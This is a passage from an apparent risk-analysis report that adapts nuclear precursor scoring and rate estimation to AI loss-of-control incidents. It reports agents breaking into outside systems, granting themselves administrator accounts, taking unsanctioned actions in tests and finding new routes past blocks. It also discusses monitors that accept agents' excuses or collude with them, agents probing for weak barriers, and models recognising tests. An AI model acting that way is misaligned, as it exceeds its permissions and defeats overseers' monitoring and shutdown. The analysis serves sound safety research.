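NRC engineers first screen out reports that have no bearing on core damage. AI analysts could likewise screen out events that have no known path to the chosen end state. The 20 visa applications would probably be dropped at this stage, but a break-in at another company's servers would be kept.

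For the events that remain, the tree can start when an agent acts on an outside system without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists four kinds of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Most of these have already failed once an agent has acted without permission, so the tree needs only the barriers that come afterwards. A simple version has four branches, with invented probabilities.

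| What happens next | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| Monitoring misses the action until it is too late | 0.2 |
| The agent gains a lasting foothold (access that outlives its task) | 0.05 |
| Shutdown fails | 0.1 |
| A catastrophe follows | 0.01 |

Suppose a monitor caught the agent within minutes and nothing else went wrong. Under the NRC's rules the monitor gets no credit for having worked, so all four figures stay as they are:

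0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The score is 1 in 100,000. That would make a reactor event a precursor, but nobody has set a threshold for AI.

If the monitor missed the action, the monitor's figure becomes 1 and the score rises to 0.00005. If the agent also gained a foothold, only the last two figures remain and the score is 0.001, which is 100 times the original. OpenAI's July breach, in which agents gave themselves administrator accounts, would fall into this last case.

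Analysts would also have to follow the NRC's rule against treating an event as worse than it was. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a test, so an analyst couldn't score the breach as if they had been trying to shut down a power grid.

Sometimes a barrier is missing and nothing happens. The analyst can then use a version of the reactor programme's ΔCDP. Suppose a company's monitor is out of order for a week, and its agents act on outside systems without permission twice a week on average. Without the monitor, each such action has a 0.00005 chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 0.00001. The fault therefore added:

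2 × (0.00005 − 0.00001) = 0.00008

This calculation needs to know how often agents do such things, which a company can learn only by counting them.

### When the monitor and the shutdown fail together

The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the probability of failure given everything that has already gone wrong. Suppose the 0.1 for shutdown comes from drills in which one attempt in ten failed. In the tree, the shutdown has to work on an agent that the monitor has missed and that has gained a foothold. Whatever defeated the monitor may also tend to defeat the shutdown. If shutdown fails in eight of ten such cases, the score is:

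0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.00008

That is eight times the original, and the drills could easily miss the problem. Only one event in 100 gets past the first two branches (0.2 × 0.05). A shutdown system that failed 80% of the time in those cases and about 9% of the time in all others would still fail 10% of the time on average.

The two barriers, monitoring and shutdown, can fail together. People shut an agent down because something has alerted them to it, so if the monitor misses it, they may not know to act. One bad judgement can also defeat both barriers, as when OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed the June alert about the package service.

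Using the same model as agent and monitor creates another link between them. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius analyses a company where an AI agent does research and a second copy of the same model helps monitor it. He treats the copy as possibly able to collude with the agent. Even without colluding, the copy would be useless if it accepted the agent's excuses, as Anthropic's test monitors did in the PyPI case.

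Agents can also pass on what they learn. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audits 22 incidents and finds that seven involved several agents. In all seven, the agents communicated through an improvised channel. If one agent finds a way past a barrier and tells the others, the barrier may fail for all of them.

Most current AI risk models assume that their figures are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this assumption is rarely justified. They also point out that the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs among five figures to 45 among ten. The four figures in the example form six pairs, which is a good reason to keep the tree short.

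An analyst who can't measure the link between earlier failures and shutdown can still put an upper limit on its effect. Even if shutdown always failed in these cases, the score would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The link can therefore raise the score at most tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and the analyst can publish both figures.

### How wrong could the score be?

Suppose each of the four original figures could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. A score of 1 in 100,000 could then stand for anything from about 1 in 8 million to about 1 in 1,200. By the NRC's thresholds, the same event could be too minor to count as a precursor or almost a significant one.

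If the errors in the four figures are independent, they will partly cancel out. For example, if each figure has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, their product has a 95% chance of being within a factor of about nine. But one group of experts may have supplied all four figures. If they trust AI developers too much, they will probably have made every figure too low.

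NRC analysts face the same problem on a smaller scale. They give each uncertain figure a range, run the ranges through the plant model, and calculate the mean, which is the official score, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. They also vary important assumptions to see how much the score changes. An AI score would need this treatment even more, and would be misleading without a range.

A threefold error is also optimistic for the last branch. Nobody has evidence that 0.01 is within a factor of 100 of the truth.

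### Measuring monitors and shutdowns

Monitors are the easiest barrier to measure. Staff can plant imitation misbehaviour among the transcripts that a monitor reads, then count how much of it the monitor flags and how quickly. If the monitor misses 40 of 200 planted cases, its failure probability is 0.2, with a 95% range of about 15% to 26%. The tests are easy enough to repeat every month, much as reactor operators regularly test their backup diesel generators. Mylius's imaginary company tests its human reviewers in the same way. NIST, NSA and CISA include validating monitors among their ten recommended practices, so developers who follow the guidance should produce some of these data.

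Planted cases cover only the kinds of attempt that somebody thought to test. A monitor that catches every crude attempt to steal a password may still miss an agent that gives a persuasive excuse, so the estimate of 0.2 is more likely to be too low than too high.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a rare published figure for shutdown time. Control Room is a central system that tracks the models running across OpenAI's research infrastructure and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. The second feature removes one way a shutdown system could fail unnoticed.

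The 35-second figure measures speed from the moment someone decides to act, not the probability of failure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the halt could come a little over half an hour after the alert. That might have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took hours to spread, but it would not have helped during the days when nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in. Halting a model also doesn't stop a program it has already left running on somebody else's server.

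A company needs drills to turn the speed into a probability. It would need 29 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that its shutdown fails less than 10% of the time, and 299 to show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. The drills should test the decision to shut down as well as the shutdown mechanism. Carlucci and colleagues studied the safety documents that developers had published by mid-2026 and found that they named someone who could expand an AI system's use, but no one with the authority to pause or restrict it. The companies may well have such a person and not say so.

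Drills with a cooperative agent may prove very little. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists in its table of causes an AI system with goals its designers didn't intend, which obeys commands only when they don't conflict with those goals. A drill can show that the machinery works, but not what happens when the agent has a reason to resist, unless the testers give it one.

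### Replaying the event

Investigators can estimate some of the other figures from replays like those Anthropic and AISI ran, changing one condition at a time. Those replays already provide a few real branch probabilities. The restraint of Anthropic's research model failed more than half the time, and an explicit prohibition on attacking failed about 12% of the time for Mythos 5 in AISI's scenario.

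The same technique could replace the invented 0.05 for a foothold. Investigators could run 100 replays without a monitor and count how many end with lasting access. They can't attack a real company 100 times, so they would need a simulated one. The result would depend on how well the simulated company was defended and whether the model classified it as a likely simulation.

The accuracy of a replay depends on the record of the event. In nine of the 22 incidents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization*, the published reports don't show whether the agent could have finished its task by permitted means. In six others, the agent could not have finished the task without breaking the rules. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of task the agent had can't reproduce the event and may change the wrong condition.

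### The branch with no data

No agent has ever gained a lasting foothold and become impossible to shut down, so there are no data on how often a catastrophe would follow. The topics for future research in *The Loss of Control Playbook* include which small deviations are likely to be warning shots for something worse and how far anyone can extrapolate from them. Until somebody answers those questions, the last figure has to come from expert judgement.

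Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors make independent estimates, compare their reasons wherever they differ widely, and then revise. If the assessors still disagree, the framework uses the highest well-justified estimate, to avoid underestimating the risk. That is sensible for deciding whether a system is safe enough, but it would distort a ranking of events. The highest of ten estimates will usually be higher than the highest of three, so an event could move up the list because more people had assessed it. Using the mean, as the NRC does, would be fairer.

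Good experts are also scarce. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that useful estimates require someone who knows both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and few people know both. Some researchers have tried using language models as substitute experts. This is cheap, and some of the results correlate well with human estimates, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated. Human experts and language models also need data to calibrate against, and they have none for this branch, so even a careful, well-documented estimate will be a guess.

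Ending the tree at loss of control would avoid the guess. The original example would then score 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.001, and investigators could at least try to measure all three figures. The score would be for an outcome short of catastrophe, as core damage is.

### What AI risk modelling offers

Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of established risk methods on frontier AI as still comparatively limited, but there is more than one attempt to build on. The framework from Wisakanto and colleagues is the closest to reactor practice. Assessors trace each path forward from something an AI system can do and backward from a possible harm. They then estimate the path one step at a time, for example:

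P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Each scenario gets one of nine likelihood levels rather than a precise probability, and most levels span a factor of ten. A table combines the likelihood level with the harm level to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

The framework estimates what may happen over a period such as one or five years rather than scoring past events, but its table gives some idea of how much precision a score needs. If the catastrophe belongs to the highest harm level, 0.00001 and 0.00008 both produce a risk level of 7. Even the full 81-fold error in either direction would keep the result between 6 and 8. So the dependence problem and the bad data matter less if a rough idea of seriousness is enough. But a scale this coarse might give half of a year's near misses the same number.

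Other researchers use finer-grained numbers and try to show how uncertain they are. In a method by Murray and colleagues that Jackson and colleagues describe, experts estimate values for each step in an attack, and a computer repeatedly draws random values from the spread of their answers to get a range for the total harm. Jackson and colleagues also propose *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that feed into it. A network could directly represent that shutdown is more likely to fail when the monitor has failed, but it requires many more numbers. A yes-or-no factor that depends on three others requires eight probabilities, one for each combination, and one that depends on five others requires 32.

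Carlucci and colleagues doubt that event trees suit loss of control. A tree needs a clear first event, but control might be lost gradually, as reviewers get used to approving an agent's work and safeguards become outdated. They add that there is no standard list of steps towards loss of control, no historical case, and no mature test of what models tend to do unasked. These are good reasons not to use a tree to forecast loss of control without an incident to start from. They are weaker when an agent has already broken into a system, because the first event is then known and investigators have a record of the steps that followed. But a programme that scored only such events would miss a gradual decline.

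Carlucci et al. and Mylius instead use STPA, in which an analyst examines how each control in a system could become unsafe. Someone might fail to use a control, use it when they shouldn't, use it too early or too late, or stop using it too soon or too late. For the control "shut down the agent", Mylius lists the case where a team acts only after a delay. An analyst who drew a branch with just "works" and "fails" could easily have overlooked that case.

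STPA can't replace the scoring because it produces no probabilities, but it is useful beforehand for finding branches missing from the tree. It needn't take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction could probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Severity scores are a different thing

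The federal guidance leaves severity scores to each developer, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that without a standard way to classify AI incidents, it is hard to compare different companies' classifications. A common scale doesn't seem imminent. In its November bulletin on incident management, NIST mentions plans to update its response guidelines and work on evidence collection, but not a severity scale.

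Companies need severity scores to decide whom to alert immediately. These scores usually reflect harm that has occurred or seems about to occur, so they can differ greatly from precursor scores. One of OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted software image, apparently without doing any harm, so a severity score based on harm would rank that event below the false murder tip, while a precursor score would probably rank it far above. Developers should record both scores, because a combined number would not show which one was high.

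### What if the agent looks for the weak barrier?

The most serious objection to the whole method is that AI agents don't fail the way reactor parts do. Pumps and valves fail because of wear, bad design or human error, whereas an agent may try one barrier after another until one fails. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling advanced AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and conclude that failure rates for individual components are not enough.

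The example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the 0.05 chance of gaining a foothold applies to a single attempt, and the agent tries ten different systems. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The score rises eightfold, to 0.00008. If shutdown also fails in eight of ten such cases, the score rises to 0.00064, 64 times the original. Real agents have been this persistent. After OpenAI blocked one flaw, agents soon got online through another.

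More attempts also give the monitor more chances to catch one. If it had a 20% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, it would miss all ten about once in 10 million times. But if it doesn't recognise that kind of attack, it will probably miss all ten. The true score could lie almost anywhere between these cases, depending on how the failures are linked, which is what developers know least about.

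Part of the answer is to test barriers against an agent that is trying to get past them. Testers could give a capable agent a fixed number of hours to evade a monitor and count how often the agent succeeds, rather than measure how often the monitor misses one planted case. The resulting failure rate would include the effect of the agent's search for a weak point, but it would go out of date quickly as agents improve. For example, a failure probability measured with GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's Zero Energy network couldn't be reused for GPT-6.2 Astra. The NRC can pool decades of diesel generator tests because those failure rates don't depend on an adversary whose abilities keep improving.

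### A ranking may survive bad numbers

Defenders of the method can reply that people don't have to believe the absolute numbers to use it. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still identify the same countermeasure as the most helpful. They suggest that this consistency may matter more for decisions than accuracy does.

For events on the same tree, part of the ranking is certain. An event in which the monitor failed and the agent gained a foothold can't score lower than one in which only the monitor failed, whatever the true probabilities are, because replacing a probability with 1 never makes a product smaller. An error in the last figure doesn't change the ranking either. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, every score falls a hundredfold.

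The ranking of two events is less reliable when different barriers failed in each. Suppose that in one event the monitor missed the agent and nothing else went wrong, which scores 0.00005. In another, the monitor caught the agent but the first attempt to shut it down failed. This event ranks higher, with a score of 0.2 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But if shutdown really fails 30% of the time instead of 10%, a threefold error that is not unusual here, the first event's score rises to 0.00015 and the order reverses.

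Comparisons between different paths are weaker still. A break-in by an agent and an attempt to get a model's help with a biological weapon have different final branches, so the errors in those branches don't cancel. Keeping a separate ranking for each path would be safer.

A regulator with 50 break-ins to consider and enough staff to investigate five could still use such a list to choose which five, even if every score were 100 times too high. But it couldn't tell from the list whether five investigations were enough.

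## Can precursor records yield a rate of AI catastrophe?

To decide whether five investigations are enough, a regulator needs an expected rate of catastrophes, per year or per million agent runs. Reactor analysts published their first such rate in 1982, and the industry objected that it was 30 times too high. The analysts had a real accident in their data and understood fairly well how reactors fail. AI developers have no such accident in their data and no comparable understanding of how their systems fail, so their records can already give useful rates for particular behaviours in particular settings, but not for a catastrophe.

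### Adding up the scores

The simplest method adds the scores of all the precursors in a period and divides by the exposure:

estimated rate = (CCDP₁ + CCDP₂ + CCDP₃ + …) ÷ reactor-years

Suppose plants run for 200 reactor-years and have ten precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. On average, the ten precursors would produce 0.01 accidents, so the estimated rate is 0.01 ÷ 200, or one accident per 20,000 reactor-years.

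*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains why the precursor method should work. A full risk model adds up every accident path the analysts can think of, each weighted by how likely it is to begin. The precursor method adds up only the paths that did begin, so the weights come from how often each path began in the past.

### Why the sum comes out too high

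The method counts some failures twice. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues, 1984) shows this with a single barrier. Suppose an initiating event happens 100 times and the barrier fails in five of them. The analysts enter a failure probability of 1 for each of those five, and the barrier's average failure probability, 0.05, for each of the other 95, because a barrier that worked might have failed. The total is 5 + 95 × 0.05, or 9.75 failures, although only five happened.

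Both rules make sense for scoring one event, but adding the scores together causes a problem that gets worse with more barriers. In the earlier example of a plant with two diesel generators, a loss of grid power had a 0.0001 chance of ending in core damage. But the analysts calculate the score after they know which diesels started.

| After the grid fails | How often | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both diesels start | 0.941 | 0.0001 |
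| One diesel fails | 0.058 | 0.003 |
| Both diesels fail | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The average score is 0.00037, nearly four times the true figure. The overcount is smaller if the initiating event tends to disable the barrier. Cottrell and colleagues put the overcount at a factor of between one and two for each barrier, depending on how closely the failures are linked, and acknowledge that their estimate is biased.

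Estimating a rate from precursors is also partly circular. *Lessons learned on probabilistic methodology for precursor analyses* (Babst et al., 2016) points out that precursor analysts take their scores from existing risk models. If a model gives a pump a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when the truth is 1 in 100, every score that depends on the pump is ten times too low, and so is that part of the sum. The rate therefore can't fully check the model that produced it. The record does provide independent evidence of how often the events happen and whether the model includes them. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that 30% of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from the NRC's models.

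### Counting each event once

*Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983) describes a correction that NRC staff suggested in the early 1980s. Analysts decide in advance which part of each accident path they will observe and which part will remain hypothetical. For the plant with two diesels, the observed part could be the loss of grid power. Every loss then scores 0.0001, whether or not the diesels work. With 30 losses in 1,000 reactor-years, the rate is 30 × 0.0001 ÷ 1,000, or 3 in a million, which is correct on average. The analysts can still use the diesel failures, but only to improve the figure of 0.03 for a diesel. The drawback is that analysts cannot choose a split in advance for a kind of event that nobody foresaw.

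Bier, Abramson, and the team of Cooke and Goossens also proposed alternatives to the plain sum. A Los Alamos paper, *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, compares all four methods on events from 1990 to 1993. Since nobody knows the true rate of core damage, the comparison could show how far the methods disagree but not which is right. *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (Bier and Yi, 1995) instead uses simulations, in which researchers can set the true rate.

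Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, showed that the sum overestimates the rate of core damage and proposed a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. A Bayesian estimate starts from a *prior*, a rate that seems reasonable before anyone looks at the data, and adjusts it as data come in. One convenient way to do this is to treat the prior as imaginary experience. If the prior is worth *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, and the plants then have *k* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the new estimate is:

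(a + k) ÷ (b + T)

Suppose the prior is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. After 5,000 more reactor-years, the estimate falls to 1 in 15,000 if there was no accident and rises to 2 in 15,000 if there was one. Counting only the new data would give zero in the first case and 1 in 5,000 in the second, so a single accident would change the estimate three times as much.

Analysts can update each branch of an AI event tree in the same way. Suppose experts initially think a monitor misses one attack in ten, and analysts count that opinion as one miss in ten trials. If testers then find that the monitor misses 40 attacks of 200, the estimate becomes 41 ÷ 210, or about 0.2, and the experts' opinion has little effect on it. But no event has tested the last branch, from a failed shutdown to catastrophe. If the experts started with 0.01 for that branch, the estimate would still be 0.01 after a million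 harmless runs, because none of them would have reached it.

The branches also depend on each other. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) explains that a Bayesian analysis needs a prior that reflects this dependence, because a safety system generally has a different probability of failing in an accident than in normal conditions.

A more elaborate version, the *hierarchical* Bayesian method, pools data from similar systems. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applies it to the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident. In AISI's security challenge, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. A hierarchical estimate would give each of the five a low rate instead of zero, because the other two models took such actions in the same test. The exact rate would depend on how similar the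 analyst thinks the models are.

### What the 1982 study found

The best test of the summed estimator is its track record. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) applied it to American reactor events from 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of this estimate. The other large contributors were the fire at Browns Ferry and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California.

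In its preface, the laboratory said the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. It also questioned whether anyone could tell if, under the conditions of early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should be expected every four years or every hundred.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, reviewed the study that September and concluded that the rate was about 30 times too high. That implies roughly 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. According to Minogue, INPO had several objections:

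- The event trees left out equipment that could have stopped an accident.
- The study gave operators too little credit for improvising.
- Some of the failures it counted were not relevant.

INPO also counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding the precursors from those extra years, which was bound to lower its estimated rate. It gave the industry credit for repairs made since Three Mile Island as well. That is reasonable in a forecast, but it doesn't show that the study was wrong about the 1970s.

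Minogue, who ran the NRC's research office, called the figure the least reliable frequency in the study, because results further along an event tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation. Even the failure probability of the emergency feedwater system, an early branch, came from only eight events. He ranked the list of dangerous events as the programme's most useful product and the overall rate as its least useful.

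### Forty years later

| Estimate | Core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Minarick and Kukielka, US precursors, 1969–1979 | 17 to 45 |
| Revised figure for the same years, in Cottrell and colleagues | 23 |
| INPO, implied by its factor of 30 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Average of published plant risk studies in 1983, in Minogue | about 3 |
| Cottrell and colleagues, US precursors, 1980–1981 | 1.6 |
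| Wheatley and colleagues, US precursors since 1980 | 0.6 |
| Wheatley and colleagues, actual accidents worldwide | 3.3 |

The 1982 study's high rate clearly didn't last. Wheatley and colleagues count about 3,440 American reactor-years from 1980 onwards. At the 1982 rate, we would expect between 6 and 15 core damage accidents in that time, but there were none. Even at the low end of that range, the chance of having no accidents is about 0.3%. At INPO's implied rate, the expected number is below one, and zero accidents is the most likely outcome.

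INPO's figure was therefore a much better forecast, but it looks too low for the 1970s. American plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and at INPO's rate the chance of any core damage accident in that time was only 2% to 6%. The 1982 study's rate gives a more plausible 49% to 83%, but that study was done after the accident and included it.

The most likely explanation is that both figures were partly right and the plants changed. Minarick and Kukielka had expected repairs to cut the rate considerably. In the revised figures, the rate fell more than tenfold between 1969–1979 and 1980–1981, although Cottrell and colleagues concluded only that the trend was downward. The NRC still adds up precursor scores into an index of total risk, but it uses the index to see whether risk is rising or falling, which doesn't require the absolute level to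 be right.

### What Fukushima did to the estimates

Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That gives a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from 1 to 10. A risk model with a rate of 1 per 100,000 reactor-years would have predicted 0.15 accidents over the same period.

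The range is wide even assuming that the accidents were independent. The three at Fukushima were not, because one tsunami caused them all. If they count as a single accident, the worldwide rate drops to 2 per 10,000. The same tsunami flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, where one of four outside power lines survived and good accident management prevented core damage.

For Japan, South Korea and India together, precursors other than the 2011 events give a rate of 1.4 damaged cores per 10,000 reactor-years, similar to western Europe's. Over the region's 2,800 reactor-years, this implies a 32% chance of at least one damaged core, so a single accident would not have been surprising. If reactors fail independently, the chance of three or more was below 1%. The precursor record was a tolerable guide to how often an accident might begin, but it did not show that one event could destroy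 three reactors at once. A single cause could similarly make thousands of copies of one AI model fail together.

Errors of this kind make a rate too low, whereas double-counting makes it too high, and the two do not necessarily cancel out. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that calculated core damage rates are generally too low because the calculation can't account for links between the initiating events and the protections against them. For example, a tsunami can cut the power and also flood the backup generators.

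### Rates from the incidents of 2026

Analysts can calculate how often an AI behaviour occurs without an event tree, but the results vary widely.

| Behaviour | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins found in Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 runs | 4 in 100,000 |
| Break-ins found in its wider search | 7 of about 481 million transcripts | 1.5 in 100 million |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's challenge, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | 21% |
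| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs | 3% |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's challenge, five other models | 0 of 44 runs | 0% |

AISI's rate of 21% is about 5,000 times Anthropic's 4 in 100,000. As with the gap between Anthropic's own two searches, most of the difference comes from exposure. Every AISI run gave an agent a security challenge and a working internet connection, and probably only a few of Anthropic's 141,006 runs did. If the rate in those comparable runs were also 21%, about 29 of them would be enough to produce the six break-ins, and the other 140,977 runs would only have increased the denominator.

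The counts also measure different things. AISI counted acts milder than breaking into a company, such as creating fake accounts. Nine of its ten affected runs involved Mythos 5, but only one of Anthropic's six did. Four of Anthropic's six were attacks on the same company, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

Averaging across models doesn't help, because AISI's overall rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, doesn't describe any of the seven models. NRC staff similarly objected that the 1982 study's industry average could have come mostly from a few bad plants.

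Small samples leave a wide range of possible rates even when the setting is clear. Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs are consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 36%, if the runs were independent, which they weren't entirely. The figure is still useful to AISI, which should expect something like 10 to 36 runs with unsanctioned actions if it ran the same challenge 100 more times with the same model. Neither this rate nor Anthropic's predicts much about an agent that edits spreadsheets.

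### What can a clean record prove?

A clean record doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If each trial has a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the five models with no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, it gives an upper bound of about 7%, which is far below Mythos 5's 21% but still well above zero.

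The rule gives very weak reassurance about catastrophes. If agents have completed a billion runs without one, the 95% upper bound is 3 in a billion per run, which would still allow three catastrophes a year at a billion runs a year. Showing that the rate is below one per century would take 300 billion runs without a catastrophe, or 300 years at the same level of use. Treating each year as one trial is no better, since four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual chance above about 53%.

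Even these bounds assume that trials are independent and that the next trial resembles earlier ones, and neither assumption holds for AI. A million runs of one model on similar tasks may all be safe for the same reason, and a change to the prompt may then make all later runs unsafe. The million runs may provide little more evidence than a single run about what happens after the change.

The models also change within months. Suppose AISI had run GPT-5.6 Sol on its Zero Energy network 300 times and it had failed every time. The rule of three would have correctly put its success rate below 1%, but that bound would not have indicated that GPT-6 Astra would succeed in every completed run. Reactors change too, as the fall in the 1980s shows, but engineers made most of those changes to reduce the danger, whereas AI developers change models mainly to make them more capable.

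### Forecasting rare behaviour from near the extremes

A more promising method works even if the rare behaviour never occurs during testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model's answer to a given query is partly random. Each query has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If that chance is small but not zero, a tester who asks once will probably see a harmless answer.

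The method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries like those that users will send.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
3. Take the highest few probabilities and plot them, on a suitable scale, against how rare they are in the sample.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

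Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century, gives a reason to expect a nearly straight line on the scale −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 100 million chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. Every tenfold increase in queries then reduces −ln p by a quarter, where p is the worst query's chance of a harmful answer. The worst of 10,000 queries should have a chance of about 1 in 30,000, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. With enough users, somebody will get the harmful answer, even though a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

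Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. They also report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries, and for power-seeking actions as well as dangerous answers. An error of up to a factor of ten is small compared with the 5,000-fold gap between the two rates from 2026.

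The forecast assumes, however, that real queries resemble the test queries. A criminal who searches for the one prompt that works breaks that assumption. The forecast would also miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the sample, because ordinary queries would give no sign of it. The measurements also have to be repeated for each new model.

Probabilities are even harder to estimate for long agent runs. A break-in can take an agent many hours, and testers can't get its probability from a single answer, so they would have to replay many situations many times. AISI replayed one version of the Mythos 5 incident 25 times, but the method depends on measuring small probabilities, and 25 samples can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. The method also forecasts only what a model will do, not whether anyone gets hurt.

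### Which rates are within reach?

Developers can now estimate how often a specific model behaves in a specific way in a specific setting. Someone can check an estimate such as "Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions in 10% to 36% of runs of this challenge" by running the challenge again. Developers can also measure how often a monitor misses planted attacks, and they can use the method of Jones and colleagues to forecast some behaviours too rare to appear in testing. They could show how accurate such estimates are by publishing a forecast for the next month's runs and then the result.

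The rate of loss of control inside a company is harder to estimate, but it may be possible. The estimate would require a full count of unsanctioned actions, the number of runs, and tests of the monitor and the shutdown system under attack. Developers could start collecting all of these now, although how failures of the different barriers are linked would remain uncertain for some time.

The summed estimator will produce a catastrophe rate, but there is little reason to believe it. Suppose a developer records 100 incidents in a year. Using the earlier invented event tree, 98 of them score 0.00001 and two score 0.001. The sum is about 0.003, or one catastrophe every 340 years. If the guess for the last branch is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the estimate becomes one every 34,000 years. Both estimates use the same 100 incidents, so counting incidents more carefully wouldn't narrow the gap.

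## Do more near misses mean more danger?

Nobody can yet give a believable rate of AI catastrophe, so people watch the number of incidents instead. That number can rise because models behave worse, people use them more, monitors detect more, or people become more willing to report what they see. When the Loss of Control Observatory's monthly count almost doubled in July 2026, some news stories emphasised the rise as if it measured danger.

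### Why did the count go up?

Each explanation predicts something different about the rest of the data.

| Cause of the rise | Events per run, with the same detector | Results of a fixed test on newer models | Share of recorded events that got past a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models behave worse | Rises | Worse | Could go either way |
| People use them more | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
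| Monitors notice more | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually falls |
| People report more | Unchanged | Unchanged | Usually falls |

The share in the last column usually falls when monitoring improves or people report more readily. Both changes mostly add mild events, because serious ones were more likely to become known anyway.

Suppose a developer has these (invented) records for two successive years:

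| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 million | 5 million |
| Recorded attempts to leave the sandbox | 100 | 1,000 |
| Successful attempts | 10 | 50 |
| Break-ins at outside organisations | 1 | 5 |

Recorded attempts rose tenfold, but runs rose fivefold, so attempts per run only doubled. Escapes and break-ins per run didn't change. Either the models make attempts twice as often and the sandbox has improved, or the monitor now detects failed attempts it used to miss. The developer can find out by running the old monitor on the second year's transcripts. If it flags about 500 attempts, the doubling comes from the new monitor. If it flags about 1,000, the models are making attempts more often.

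Five break-ins are worse than one even if growth in use explains the increase and the models haven't got worse, though people often treat that explanation as harmless. A developer who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last should look at the rate per run, while a government that wants to know how much harm to prepare for should look at the total.

Giving models the same fixed test removes differences in use, monitoring and reporting, because the testers choose the number of runs and can read every transcript. In AISI's simulations, for example, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, fixed tests become less reliable over time, because newer models may recognise them or developers may keep adjusting a model until it passes. Testers can check for this by writing fresh versions of old scenarios. If a new model behaves well in the old version but badly in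 the fresh one, most of its improvement is specific to the old test.

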